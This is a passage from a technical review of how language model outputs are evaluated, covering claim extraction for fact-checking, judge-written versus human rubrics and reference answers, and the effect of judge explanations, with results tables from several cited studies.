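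**Silent correction** occurs when the extractor turns a false statement into a true one. Wanner and colleagues use the invented sentence "Charles Babbage was a French mathematician, philosopher, and food critic." A model that has learned that Babbage was English might extract the claim "Charles Babbage was an English mathematician". The verifier would rightly accept this claim, and the metric would count the text's error as a correct fact. The correction depends on what the extractor has learned, so the risk should be greatest for well-known facts and may grow as extractors improve. None of the studies discussed here measured how often this happens. A direct test would be to plant errors in a text and count how many remain in the extracted claims.

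### How Wanner and colleagues measured extraction

Checking each claim against the sentence it came from can expose inventions and silent corrections, because "English" does not follow from "French". Wanner and colleagues built a measure on this idea. *DecompScore* is the average number of claims per text that their source sentences support. They computed it for biographies of 500 people by each of 12 models, 6,000 in all, and then ran FActScore's verifier on the same claims:

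| Extraction method | Claims per biography | Supported by source sentence | DecompScore | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore's prompt | 32.6 | 97.2% | 31.7 | 35.3% |
| Prompt from Chen and colleagues | 32.9 | 97.2% | 32.1 | 34.9% |
| Prompt from WiCE, a fact-checking dataset | 20.2 | 98.1% | 20.0 | 33.0% |
| Wanner and colleagues' prompt | 43.5 | 96.0% | 42.3 | 33.0% |
| Prompt that includes a grammatical parse | 28.1 | 93.9% | 27.1 | 33.8% |
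| Parser, with a model rewriting its output | 33.2 | 86.0% | 29.2 | 24.1% |

The prompt with the highest DecompScore shows the model eight examples from a set of 21 sentences that the researchers split by hand. Each claim in the examples states a property of one thing or a relation between two things, following Bertrand Russell's idea of atomic facts. The examples seem to matter more than the instruction, since the first two prompts use the same examples and give almost the same results.

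The finer splitting method and the WiCE prompt both averaged 33.0%, so finer splitting does not always raise the average score. The results differed by model, however. The finer method gave a lower score than the WiCE prompt for GPT-4's biographies (51.1% versus 54.8%) but a higher one for those of StableLM, a much weaker model (13.8% versus 11.6%). FActScore's length penalty may explain some of this, since a method that writes few claims could trigger it more often.

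The extraction method can change the ranking. With FActScore's own prompt, GPT-4 came first at 55.9%, ahead of ChatGPT at 52.2% and Alpaca 65B at 46.9%. With the parser, GPT-4 scored 35.6%, behind ChatGPT at 36.8% and Alpaca 65B at 36.5%. As in the two-text example, GPT-4 fell behind because the parser made more mistakes on its sentences, which supported only 83.2% of the claims extracted from them, compared with 93.7% for Alpaca 65B.

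Wanner and colleagues recommend removing any claim that its source sentence does not support. Doing this put GPT-4 back above Alpaca 65B (43.8% to 39.4%), but still behind ChatGPT (45.1%). Removing unsupported claims cannot restore the content they should have expressed.

DecompScore has weaknesses too. It rewards quantity, so an extractor could raise it by writing the same claim twice, and nobody knows how many claims a text should yield. It also relies on a language model to compare claims with sentences. If that model draws on its own knowledge, it might accept the corrected claim about Babbage. Wanner and colleagues therefore also examined two sentences by hand and found that every method missed some claims. One sentence gave the date and place of Alfred Hitchcock's death, but no method extracted the fact that he had died.

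### Does splitting improve the verdict?

Splitting a statement into claims can introduce extraction faults, but a verifier that checks the statement whole can easily overlook a single false detail. *MiniCheck* gives the example of a sentence stating that airlines consider weather and labour problems beyond their control, but that experts disagree. In the source, the expert disagrees only about labour, so a verifier checking the whole sentence must notice that one of its four facts is wrong.

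Tang and colleagues tested the idea on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of ten datasets that supply the documents to check against. Liu and colleagues used ClearFacts, which also supplies evidence, and Tran and colleagues used five public fact-checking datasets, including FEVER and SciFact. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, used PHEMEPlus, a set of Twitter rumours paired with news articles, and MMM-Fact, which has several sources for each statement. Their results differ widely:

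| Test | Measure | Whole statement | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 on LLM-AggreFact | Balanced accuracy | 75.3 | 75.6 |
| Qwen3.5-397B on ClearFacts | F1 | 86.2 | 85.9 |
| Fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on FEVER | Accuracy | 89.8 | 90.0 |
| Fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on SciFact | Accuracy | 54.1 | 79.9 |
| Qwen3-14B on PHEMEPlus, given the right verdict on each claim | F1 | 56.4 | 62.7 |
| Qwen3-14B on MMM-Fact | F1 | 75.5 | 68.8 |

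Tang and colleagues, like Liu and colleagues, use the strict rule described earlier, which fails a statement if any of its claims fails. Suppose each statement contains three facts, and the verifier again accepts 95% of true claims and 20% of false ones. After the statements are split into single-fact claims, 0.95³ ≈ 86% of flawless statements pass and 1 − 0.2 × 0.95² ≈ 82% of statements with one false fact fail, giving a balanced accuracy of 84%.

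Whether splitting improves accuracy depends on how well the verifier judges whole statements. If it passes 92% of flawless statements and rejects 80% of flawed ones, its balanced accuracy is 86%, and splitting lowers that by 2 points. If it rejects only 50% of flawed ones, its balanced accuracy is 71%, and splitting raises that by 13 points.

The results for strong verifiers fit this pattern. On ClearFacts, splitting lowered accuracy mainly because the method rejected more true statements. Tang and colleagues had trained their own model on examples that required checking every fact in a sentence, and splitting lowered its balanced accuracy from 74.7% to 73.3%. The changes for other small verifiers ranged from −3.3 to +1.2 points. For GPT-4, splitting added 0.3 points and raised the cost of the test from $107 to $212.

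The strict rule makes rejections more common, which raises accuracy if most statements are false. In SciFact, 124 of the 188 statements are false, so rejecting every statement would give an accuracy of 66%, well above the verifier's 54.1% on whole statements. Tran and colleagues attribute the gain of 25.8 points to statements that bundle several assertions. They give an example of two statements that differ only in whether the gene variant APOE4 delays or causes the loss of certain neurons. The verifier accepted both whole statements, apparently because the evidence supported everything else in them, but rejected the false one after the statements were split.

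Splitting statements into claims could plausibly help, but only 12% of the statements in SciFact use a conjunction to join separate assertions. If splitting helped only those, it could add at most 12 points. Much of the gain may instead come from rejecting more statements. The paper also describes the rule for combining claims inconsistently, once as a majority vote and once as refuting the statement if any claim is refuted. The other large gain, 15.9 points on LIAR-PLUS, also started from an accuracy near 50%. On the remaining three datasets, splitting added 0.2 to 2.1 points.

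Tran and colleagues also ran FActScore's splitting prompt with the same verifier. On CovidFact, accuracy was 69.1% for whole statements, 71.2% with their own splitting method and 49.4% with FActScore's. At least with this verifier, a bad split can lower accuracy far more than a good one raises it.

Lu and colleagues argue that each verifier works best with claims that contain a certain number of facts. They define *atomicity* as log₂ of that number, so a claim with one fact has an atomicity of 0 and a claim with four has 2. They measured confidence as the gap between the probabilities a verifier assigns to "true" and "false". With retrieved evidence, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters was most confident about single facts, an older Llama model about pairs, and a fine-tuned T5 model about groups of four.

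They then trained a small model to decide, claim by claim, whether to split further. Its reward was the change in the verifier's confidence, which they used because the new claims have no labels and because confidence had a correlation of 0.88 with accuracy. For statements with two or four facts, confidence rose by an average of 0.07. Accuracy rose by 0.12 on statements from Perplexity, an AI search engine. On four-fact statements from ChatGPT, however, accuracy was lower than that of every fixed splitting method under all three verification procedures, even though confidence rose. With retrieved evidence, it was 0.65, compared with 0.81 to 0.89 for the other methods.

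The label mix may explain this as well. For the two procedures without retrieval, six of the eight results for fixed methods on these ChatGPT statements were exactly 0.835. On the corresponding Perplexity statements, five of eight were exactly 0.392. This repetition suggests the verifier was rejecting everything, so accuracy equalled the share of false statements. A method that rejected fewer statements would be more accurate on Perplexity's mostly true statements and less accurate on ChatGPT's mostly false ones. The results followed this pattern, so the experiment is weak evidence that matching claim size to the verifier improves its judgements.

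**Evidence and labels for each claim.** Akhter and colleagues propose that splitting helps only if each claim comes with its own evidence. They split 399 rumours into 1,169 claims. PhD students labelled each claim true, false or unverified and marked the sentences that justified the label. Qwen3-14B then judged the rumours themselves, leaving out those that remained unverified. Its F1 was .564 for whole rumours, and these are the results after splitting:

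| Verdicts on the claims | Same evidence repeated for every claim | Evidence matched to each claim |
|---|---|---|
| None supplied | .581 | .549 |
| Correct verdicts from the annotators | .587 | .627 |
| Verdicts predicted by Qwen3-14B | .434 | .596 |

The gain of .063 required both matched evidence and the correct verdict on every claim. That makes it an oracle ceiling, and a generous one because the annotators had chosen the evidence to justify their verdicts. With matched evidence alone, F1 was lower than for whole rumours, although balanced accuracy was slightly higher (.622 compared with .607). The realistic version, which used predicted verdicts, reached .596 with matched evidence, but on a smaller test set and still with evidence selected by people.

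The loss on MMM-Fact occurred with repeated evidence and no verdicts. The same set-up on PHEMEPlus scored .581, slightly better than using whole rumours, so the lack of matched evidence cannot by itself explain the loss. The length of the prompt may be a cause, since each statement in MMM-Fact has six to ten sources and the prompt repeated all of them after every claim.

Tang and colleagues note that splitting may still be necessary for retrieval, even if it isn't for verification, because a search for one specific fact may find a passage that a search for a long sentence would miss. Liu and colleagues say their comparison does not test this possible advantage. Decontextualization, which rewrites sentences to make them self-contained, may also help retrieval. It left GPT-4's balanced accuracy at 75.3%, but in that test the documents were already provided. A search engine given only "He won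 it in 1921" would not have the name of the person or of what he won.

### Scoring extraction and verification separately

Zheng and colleagues score claim extraction and verdicts separately against reference claims with known labels, to show where mistakes arise. They match each extracted claim with at most one reference claim, and only if the two strings are similar enough. The extraction score is an F1 that falls if the extractor misses reference claims or writes extra ones. The verdict score is the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims, calculated only on matched claims.

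EAVer is a single trained model that groups related claims and searches only when its confidence is low, about three times per text. The EAVer paper uses two benchmarks. One has the same name as VeriFastScore, a faster successor to VeriScore, and the other, FaStFact-Bench, has human annotations.

| | VeriFastScore data: extraction | Verdicts | FaStFact-Bench: extraction | Verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
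| FActScore | 59.4 | 64.8 | 31.0 | 64.6 |
| SAFE | 58.9 | 63.4 | 56.8 | 62.1 |
| VeriScore | 77.5 | 63.4 | 46.6 | 60.9 |
| EAVer, based on Qwen3-8B | 81.5 | 73.4 | 74.2 | 74.1 |

Different systems' verdict scores cover different claims. On FaStFact-Bench, FActScore has a slightly higher verdict score than SAFE, but its extraction score is only a little more than half of SAFE's. If the claims FActScore failed to match were harder, its verdict score overstates its accuracy. A low extraction score can also occur when no content is missing. If an extractor splits one reference claim into three, only one of the three can match it, and the other two count as errors.

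The matching rule would also count an extractor's mistake against the verifier when the extractor silently corrects a claim. If the reference claim says that the closure lasts until May and the extractor writes "March", the strings are nearly identical and would match. The verifier rightly accepts the March version, but the benchmark would score this as an error because the reference label is "unsupported".

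Reference claims also reflect the habits of whoever wrote them. If a model under test wrote them, its extraction score mostly measures whether it extracts the same claims again. A model that routinely leaves out dates would lose no points for it, because the reference would lack the dates too, while another model that included them would lose points for extra claims.

A milder form of this problem arises when a system learns from claims written in the same style as the reference claims. The VeriFastScore system had an extraction score of 81.3 on the benchmark that shares its name and 46.1 on FaStFact-Bench. EAVer learned from demonstrations that copied reference claims word for word. It scored 81.5 on the VeriFastScore data, up from 65.6 for the untrained Qwen3-8B, and 74.2 on FaStFact-Bench, up from 71.8. The larger gain may come more from matching the style of the reference claims than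 from extracting a more complete set of claims.

Liu and colleagues avoid reference claims. They ask a judge model whether the text supports each extracted claim and whether the claim makes sense on its own. They compared TriQua and VeriScore with RefChecker, which extracts triples of subject, relation and object, on 200 long answers by GPT-4:

| | Claims extracted | Supported by the text | Self-contained |
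|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 5,198 | 92.9% | 91.3% |
| VeriScore | 10,686 | 97.0% | 98.0% |
| TriQua | 10,032 | 98.5% | 95.4% |

VeriScore's claims were the most self-contained, but slightly more of them went beyond the text than TriQua's did. Qwen3.5-397B both extracted and judged the claims for all three methods. GLM-5, a judge from another model family, was stricter in most cases but ranked the methods in the same order on these answers. Neither check detects omissions. RefChecker wrote about half as many claims as the other two, and we can't tell from these percentages whether it put more into each claim or left content out.

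## Rubrics and reference answers written by the judge model

A judge model that writes its own rubric or reference answer works only from the user's request and what it learned in training. It writes a reference answer by answering the request itself, then compares the response with that answer. A claim extractor, by contrast, copies from a text, so anyone can check its claims against the sentences they came from.

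The verdict can be wrong for two reasons. A *wrong specification* is a rubric or reference answer that requires the wrong thing. An execution error, as before, is a wrong verdict despite a good artifact. MT-Bench, a widely used set of test conversations, contains a wrong specification. One question gives the corners of a triangle, (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3), and asks for its area, which is 3. GPT-4 wrote the reference answer, made a sign error and got 0. A judge that follows this reference will mark correct responses wrong, and a more careful judge will do so more consistently. If the reference gave 3 and the judge still marked a response of 3 wrong, that would be an execution error, and a better judge would help.

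In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) checked GPT-4's reference answers to 40 MT-Bench math and reasoning questions and found that 15 of the answers were wrong or inconsistent.

### RubricBench

To measure how much wrong specifications in rubrics hurt judging, Zhang and colleagues kept the judge fixed and changed only who wrote the rubric. Their benchmark, RubricBench, contains 1,147 pairs of responses from existing collections of human preferences, covering everyday chat, instruction following, science and mathematics, coding, and safety. It includes only difficult pairs. A pair counted as difficult if the instruction had several requirements, some of them unstated; if the response people had rejected looked better on the surface (at least 1.5 times as long as the other, better formatted or more confident); or if a check by several model judges found at least two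 kinds of faulty reasoning.

For each instruction, two annotators independently wrote 2 to 10 yes/no criteria without seeing the responses, and a senior reviewer merged their lists into a rubric. Most rubrics have four to six criteria. They are the weaker kind of oracle artifact, made by experts who did not know the right verdict. Each judge then chose between the two responses with no rubric, with a rubric it had written, and with the human rubric.

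| Accuracy (%) | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric | Gap between own and human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4 | 58.0 | 85.3 | 27.3 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 | 27.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0 | 56.4 | 84.7 | 28.3 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 | 24.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 | 28.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 | 22.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 | 26.7 |

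Every judge scored higher when it wrote its own rubric, but five of the seven gained less than 5 points. A human rubric added another 22 to 28 points, and strong judges gained about as much from it as the weakest, GPT-4o-mini. *Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) later tested a newer model, GPT-5.4, which scored 60.3% with its own rubrics and 61.1% with none.

More computation did not close the gap between generated and human rubrics. When Zhang and colleagues sampled 32 rubrics instead of 4, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8%, and Gemini 3 Flash's stayed between 56.7% and 57.5% regardless of how many were sampled. Revising the rubric twice changed GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 46.7% to 45.7% and Gemini's from 58.0% to 58.2%. But two criteria picked at random from the human rubric raised Gemini's accuracy to 75.4%, and eight raised it to 85.3%. The generated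 rubrics probably omit the same criteria, so sampling more of them doesn't help.

### What the generated rubrics miss

In one RubricBench instruction, the user wants generic Java code that converts any SQL query into a query for MongoDB, a different kind of database, and handles "all the cases", which is not realistic. The human rubric requires the response to say so, state which queries it supports, and implement those. The generated rubric requires a particular parsing library that the user never mentioned, a particular design pattern, and code that handles "all the cases". One response claims to convert everything but covers only some queries. The other explains the limits and handles a defined subset. The second response wins under the human rubric but loses under the generated one because it is incomplete.

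In one example, a user asks what the savings will be on 120,000 over 30 years, without giving an interest rate. The human rubric rewards a response that asks for the rate. The generated rubric checks the arithmetic, so it favours a response that assumes 3% and calculates. Generated rubrics also tend to reward compliance with harmful requests. DeepSeek-v3.2 judged 31.3% of the safety pairs correctly with its own rubrics and 95.0% with human ones. In each case, the generator wrote a checklist for fulfilling the request, when the better response was to refuse, ask a question or set limits.

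Zhang and colleagues also compared the criteria themselves. Across five methods of generating rubrics, the generated criteria matched only 26% to 54% of the human ones, and 54% to 76% of the generated criteria matched no human criterion. They call the second figure the "hallucination rate", which is misleading because it includes any valid requirement that the annotators hadn't thought of. It also includes sensible criteria that were somewhat broader than the annotators' own, because a generated criterion counted as a match only if it would accept and reject essentially the same responses as a human one.

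The hallucination rate also depends on how many criteria the model writes. The Auto-Rubric method generates 13.2 on average. If the human rubric had five criteria and exactly one generated criterion matched each of them, nothing would be missing, but the other 8.2, or 62%, would still count as hallucinated. Auto-Rubric's actual rate was 76%. When Claude Haiku 4.5 rated how necessary each criterion was, it gave the lowest rating, meaning invented or irrelevant, to 17.9% of a sample of model-written criteria and 10.1% of human ones. By that measure, most generated criteria are reasonable, and the larger problem is what they leave out. Applying the matching test to the two drafts that annotators wrote independently for the same instruction would also give a useful baseline by showing how often two competent people produce the same criteria.

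### Errors that remain with a good rubric

Even with human rubrics, the best judge was wrong on about 15% of the pairs. To find out how much of the overall loss was due to the judge, Zhang and colleagues gave 100 pairs to human evaluators and to Gemini, with both kinds of rubric:

| Accuracy | Generated rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini as judge | 54% | 83% |
| People as judges | 61% | 92% |

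This is a full substitution test, and the order of replacement hardly matters. The human rubric adds 29 points with Gemini as the judge and 31 with people. Human judges add 7 points with the generated rubric and 9 with the human one, gains small enough to be chance on 100 pairs. Most of the loss therefore comes from wrong specification. The 61% is the accuracy of people who had to follow the generated rubric even when it misled them. Nobody judged the pairs without a rubric, so the table doesn't show how much people need one. They might have come close to 92% unaided, because the right verdict in RubricBench is itself a human preference.

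The judge often makes execution errors after reading the rubric correctly. In one coding task, the rubric required a complete replacement for a function. The judge noted that one response lacked it, then chose that response for its better explanation. In another task, the response had to be a screenplay and name a real NFL quarterback. The judge found that neither response met the NFL requirement and picked the one that met four of the five criteria, as if all five were equally important.

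Zhang and colleagues count two further patterns as execution errors, but the rubric or the test may be at fault. In a question about hydration, both responses met every criterion, so the judge had to break the tie with a criterion of its own. A rubric that can't separate two responses of different quality is incomplete, which is a specification error even if experts wrote the rubric. The other pattern is a reluctance to reject both responses. Their example is again the SQL converter, where the judge preferred code that compiled, even though it had comments in place of the conversion logic. But the test required the judge to choose one of the two responses.

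A judge may also fail to respond to the criterion at all. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) tested this with 493 criteria that clinicians had written for HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations. For each criterion, a small model wrote one response intended to meet it and one intended to violate it. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, changed its verdict in only 37.7% of the pairs. In a second experiment, they kept the response and reversed the meaning of the criterion. The verdict changed for 16.8% of one model's responses and 32.2% of another's. Some of the texts may not have met or violated the criterion as intended, and a judge with 7 billion parameters is weak by current standards, so the rates should not be applied to better judges. An evaluator can, however, run the test on any judge at little expense before relying on its rubric scores.

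Bagaria and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict the judge's verdicts from the criterion alone, and it did better than chance. They take this as a sign that a rubric's wording influences the verdict, but it may only mean that some criteria are harder to meet than others. Few responses "name a drug and its correct starting dose", and many "use a polite tone", so a classifier could predict many verdicts even if the judge made no mistakes. The reversal experiments are better evidence because they compare verdicts on matched items.

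### How much the choice of pairs matters

The gap of 22 to 28 points was measured on pairs chosen to be hard, many of them because the worse response looks better. Without a rubric, DeepSeek-v3.2 was right only 38.8% of the time, well below chance. Reversing its verdicts would give 61.2%, higher than any judge in the table achieved with its own rubric. On such pairs, a judge that favors length and polish gains a lot from a human rubric, because the rubric directs it to the content.

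Rubrics have much less room to improve accuracy on ordinary pairs. Sun and colleagues ran GPT-OSS-120B on three general collections of preference pairs, RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench. Its accuracy averaged 87.0% without a rubric, so even a perfect rubric could have added only 13 points. With its own rubrics, the average fell to 78.5%. On RubricBench, writing a rubric had raised the same judge's accuracy from 55.2% to 59.0%. Whether a judge should write a rubric first therefore depends on how well it does without one. A poor rubric can lead a judge to decide by a list of minor points instead of a sound overall impression.

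### Attempts to narrow the gap

One remedy is to show the generator how experts wrote rubrics for similar requests. *RubricRAG* (Dhole, 2026) does this with Qwen3-14B and HealthBench. For each new medical question, it retrieves the 20 most similar questions from a training set and adds their physician-written rubrics to the prompt. Dhole compared the scores that 300 responses received under the generated rubrics and under the physicians' own. The Spearman correlation between the two sets of scores was .426 with no examples in the prompt, .466 with random examples and .545 with retrieved ones. Training the model on physicians' rubrics gave only .457.

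With retrieval, the share of physicians' criteria that the generated rubric missed fell from 56% to 41%, and the share of generated criteria with no counterpart among the physicians' criteria fell from 56% to 42%. But the generated criteria overlapped more. For a woman in labour at a rural health post, the rubric both rewarded advice to transfer to a hospital and deducted points for not giving it, so the same advice counted twice. Retrieval also requires a stock of expert rubrics in the same field, which many evaluators don't have.

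Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, use example responses instead of expert rubrics. Their method drafts five rubrics and tests each criterion on responses from a strong model and a weak one. The difference between the two models' pass rates is the criterion's "edge":

e(c) = pass rate of the strong model − pass rate of the weak model

The method keeps the draft with the highest average edge and adds criteria for requirements the draft does not cover. It then generates deliberately flawed responses and adds criteria for any flaws the rubric would not penalize. Finally, it removes criteria that the weak model passes clearly more often than the strong one, or that an evasive response could satisfy.

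On four benchmarks with expert rubrics, the resulting rankings of eight models' responses had an average correlation of .428 with the experts' rankings, compared with .393 for the best alternative, a relative gain of 9%. On RubricBench, accuracy was 59.8%, half a point above the best alternative and slightly below the 60.4% that Gemini 3 Pro reached with its own rubrics. The 59.8% excludes pairs whose two scores were within 0.10 of each other. The scorer also saw each criterion and response without the user's request, so the result is not directly comparable with Zhang and colleagues' 73% to 85% for human rubrics. The edge may also suit RubricBench badly, because it relies on the assumption that the stronger model's response is better. Strong models usually write polished responses, but in many RubricBench pairs people rejected the polished response.

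**Learning criteria from preferences.** Sun and colleagues came much closer to human rubrics, with the help of about 36,600 pairs of responses for which the human preference was known. A model looks at each preferred and rejected response and proposes criteria that distinguish them. These go into a bank of about 1,000 criteria. For a new request, a small network selects relevant criteria from the words of the request alone. The judge then compares the two responses on each selected criterion, and a weighted sum decides:

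F = Σ αᵢ · wᵢ · zᵢ

Here zᵢ is positive if the first response does better on criterion i and negative if the second does, αᵢ is the criterion's relevance to this request, and wᵢ is its general importance. The first response wins if F is positive. During training, the method finds pairs that it gets wrong or gets right only by a small margin, and adds criteria to separate the two responses in each pair.

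With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, accuracy on RubricBench rose from 59.0% with self-written rubrics to 82.8% with a rubric bank, close to the 83.1% reached with human rubrics. Four other judges using the same bank reached 77.4% to 82.4%. Safety was the main area where the bank did worse than human rubrics (83.8% against 92.5%), probably because the training data contained few refusals.

The learned and human rubrics were almost equally accurate, but they disagreed on 26.8% of pairs, and both were wrong on only 42 pairs (3.7%). Human rubrics therefore don't set an upper limit on how well this judge can do. In one case, the user wanted a polite email saying that they had no partners yet and would follow up later. The human rubric rewarded completeness and led the judge to choose a long reply with unrequested topics, while the learned criteria favoured the short reply that people preferred. In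 another, the user wanted a self-introduction polished. The learned criteria favoured a neat list of suggestions, while the human rubric correctly required the rewritten text.

The learned criteria may not be as good as their score suggests. Accuracy fell to 64.3% when Sun and colleagues gave the six selected criteria equal weight, but it was 81.5% when they used only the criterion with the highest weight. Coding and science make up almost half of RubricBench, yet criteria specific to those fields account for only 34 of about 45,700 selections, so the method usually chose between two pieces of code using criteria that were not about code. It may have learned which general qualities the annotators liked, such as keeping to what the user requested, which would be particularly useful on pairs where the longer response is often worse.

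The training pairs came from HelpSteer3, which is also one of RubricBench's sources. Sun and colleagues removed overlapping text, but this does not remove the preferences of annotators the two datasets share. With the learned criteria, the judge averaged 87.2% on the three general collections, only 0.2 points more than it did with no rubric.

### Errors that human rubrics miss

RubricRAG and Rubricon treat expert rubrics as the standard, so a generated criterion that catches an error the experts missed counts against the generator. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how often expert rubrics miss errors. OpenAI's o3 answered medical questions, and another model that had not seen the rubric then planted a single error in each response, such as a wrong dose or an invented study. Clinicians reviewed 117 of the altered HealthBench responses and judged in 80% of their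 reviews that the error could change the diagnosis or treatment.

A good rubric should give the altered response a lower score than the original. Farrow and colleagues measure this by adding the share of pairs in which the original scores higher to half the share of ties, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Rubrics written by physicians for HealthBench reached 0.60. Those for HealthBench Professional, which have about two criteria per question instead of eleven, were close to chance. Ties were the most common result on both benchmarks. Only three of the 13 types of error lowered the HealthBench score in most pairs.

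The physicians' rubrics were best at detecting errors a doctor would expect, such as failing to send a patient to hospital. Wrong doses and thresholds were among the errors they detected worst, although the clinicians largely agreed that these could change treatment. Someone writing a rubric without seeing the response can't list every number that might appear in it. General criteria such as "is medically accurate" cover all such errors in principle, but they leave the judge to find them unaided. In a separate test with detailed generated rubrics, removing the criteria that named specific facts raised the share of ties from 3.6% to 39% on the hardest errors.

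RubricBench would not reveal this weakness. Each of its pairs contains two responses to the same request, and one often fails a main requirement, so five good criteria can be enough to identify the better response. The estimated 85% ceiling applies to that task and does not measure how often a response that passes a human rubric contains a serious factual error.

Claims extracted from the response can cover details that no rubric author anticipated. Farrow and colleagues ran a simplified version of SAFE, a search-based fact-checking method, on 380 pairs that the rubric had scored equally. The extractor included the planted error among its claims in 88.7% of the pairs, and the verifier found no support for 87.5% of those claims, so together they caught about 78% of the errors. The method also flagged claims in 55.3% of the unaltered responses, some of which may have contained real errors.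 Unlike a rubric, fact-checking can't detect a missing warning. The two methods could complement each other if the fact-checker raised fewer false alarms.

### Reference answers

The effect of a bad reference answer to a mathematical question is easier to calculate than that of a bad rubric for an open-ended request. The answer is usually either right or wrong, while a rubric can be partly right. Suppose that, of 100 responses to questions the judge itself gets wrong, 20 are correct, 20 repeat the judge's mistake and 60 contain other mistakes. If the judge follows its own reference answer, it passes the 20 that repeat its mistake and fails the other 80, including all 20 correct ones. Its verdicts are right only for the 60 responses with other mistakes.

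Now suppose a stronger system answers the same questions and gets 60 right, repeats the judge's mistake in 10 responses, and makes other mistakes in 30. The judge passes only the 10 that repeat its mistake, so the stronger system's reported score is 10%, compared with 20% for the weaker one. The judge is now right about only the 30 responses with other mistakes. In the expression a·s + (1 − a)·l, l falls as the systems under test improve, because more of their responses are correct and conflict with the wrong reference. A shared blind spot lowers l further by increasing the number of responses that repeat the judge's mistake.

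Krumdick and colleagues tested the effect on 1,200 responses by six models. The questions were the 40 from MT-Bench, with corrected references, and 160 new ones on business and finance, with references written by experts. Three annotators with degrees in finance marked each response as correct or incorrect. The judges were five of the same six models, and they graded with no reference, with a reference they had written themselves, and with the human one. The table gives the agreement between four of the judges and the annotators, where 1 is perfect, first for all questions and then for those that the judge had answered wrongly:

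| | All: none | All: own | All: human | Judge wrong: none | Judge wrong: own | Judge wrong: human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | .48 | .52 | .68 | .21 | .24 | .67 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | .42 | .53 | .78 | .21 | .34 | .72 |
| Phi-4 | .27 | .47 | .72 | .07 | .12 | .57 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | .38 | .37 | .63 | .26 | .21 | .59 |

The judge agreed poorly with the annotators on questions it couldn't answer, and its own reference hardly helped. A human reference raised agreement on those questions by .33 to .51. Having a human reference also mattered more than the choice of judge. Yi 1.5 answered 36% of the finance questions correctly and GPT-4o answered 68%, yet Yi with human references (.63) agreed with the annotators better than GPT-4o with its own (.52). Krumdick and colleagues report the same for the smaller Qwen 2.5 7B.

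The results without any reference show the same kind of errors. A judge has to work out the right answer to grade a response, so if it can't solve the question, it grades against a wrong standard whether or not it writes its answer down. Writing the answer down lets a person check it but does not correct it.

The overall figures can hide this weakness. GPT-4o's agreement without a reference was .48 on all questions, but .46 on those it had answered correctly and .21 on the rest. The overall figure can exceed both of the others if a judge passes most responses to easy questions and fails most responses to hard ones. Such a judge will often agree with the annotators, even if it can't tell a good response from a bad one to the same question. An evaluator can detect the problem by reporting agreement separately for the questions the judge gets wrong.

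The annotators labelled the responses using the same human references as the judge, so a mistake in a reference would affect both the judge and the labels and would look like agreement. Each finance reference was checked at least twice, which makes such mistakes unlikely, but the gain from human references could be smaller with independent labels. The references were also slow to produce. Each finance question, written to be difficult and to have one clear answer, took about an hour to create.

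A correct reference did not guarantee a correct grade either. With the human references, GPT-4o's agreement with the annotators reached only .68, although the questions were meant to have unambiguous answers and the right one was in the prompt. Disagreement among the annotators explains part of this, since all three gave the same label in only 54% of cases, but some of it is probably execution error. Judges also seem to depart from wrong references. A judge that strictly followed a wrong reference would pass only wrong responses, so its agreement with the annotators could not be above zero. Yet on the questions they had answered wrongly, the four judges scored .12 to .34 with their own references. They may have overruled some of those references, or written a better answer the second time. A judge that overrules references it disagrees with will catch some wrong ones, but it will also reject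 some correct ones that it doesn't understand.

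## Rationales and highlighted passages shown to the judge

A rubric or a reference answer sets the standard for a verdict. A rationale gives reasons for a particular verdict, and a highlight directs the judge to part of a text. Both can supply evidence that the judge would have missed. If a rationale for the Harwick summary reads "The article gives March and the summary gives May", the judge can check both texts and reject the summary. But a rationale can also make the summary easier to accept through praise that is true but irrelevant to the error in the month, such as "The summary names the right bridge and reports the engineer's finding clearly".

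An evaluator can test whether a rationale informs the judge or merely persuades it by comparing how often the judge accepts right answers with how often it accepts wrong ones. An informative rationale widens the difference between the two rates, while a merely persuasive one raises both. The model may also have, in effect, reached its verdict first and generated a rationale to fit it. Such a rationale adds no evidence and can make a bad verdict look well founded.

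### The judge's own explanation

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends only on the text before it. An explanation written after the verdict can't have influenced it, so many evaluators ask the judge to explain its reasoning before giving a verdict.

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested what happens without the explanation. Thirteen judges compared pairs of answers to 650 questions and saw every pair twice, with the order reversed. The researchers counted the share of pairs on which the two verdicts did not match. In the easy set, six models of very different ability wrote the answers to each question. In the hard set, a single model wrote all six. These are the shares for six of the judges, where lower is better:

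| Judge | Easy, explains first | Easy, verdict only | Hard, explains first | Hard, verdict only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | .221 | .364 | .573 | .625 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | .133 | .191 | .415 | .550 |
| Qwen3-30B | .162 | .180 | .413 | .649 |
| GPT-5 Chat | .143 | .152 | .436 | .447 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | .072 | .082 | .250 | .244 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | .157 | .129 | .467 | .349 |

Ten of the thirteen judges became less consistent on the easy set when they had to answer directly, without an explanation. On the hard set only seven did, and DeepSeek-V3 became much more consistent. Explanations seem to help weak judges most, and they can add noise on close comparisons.

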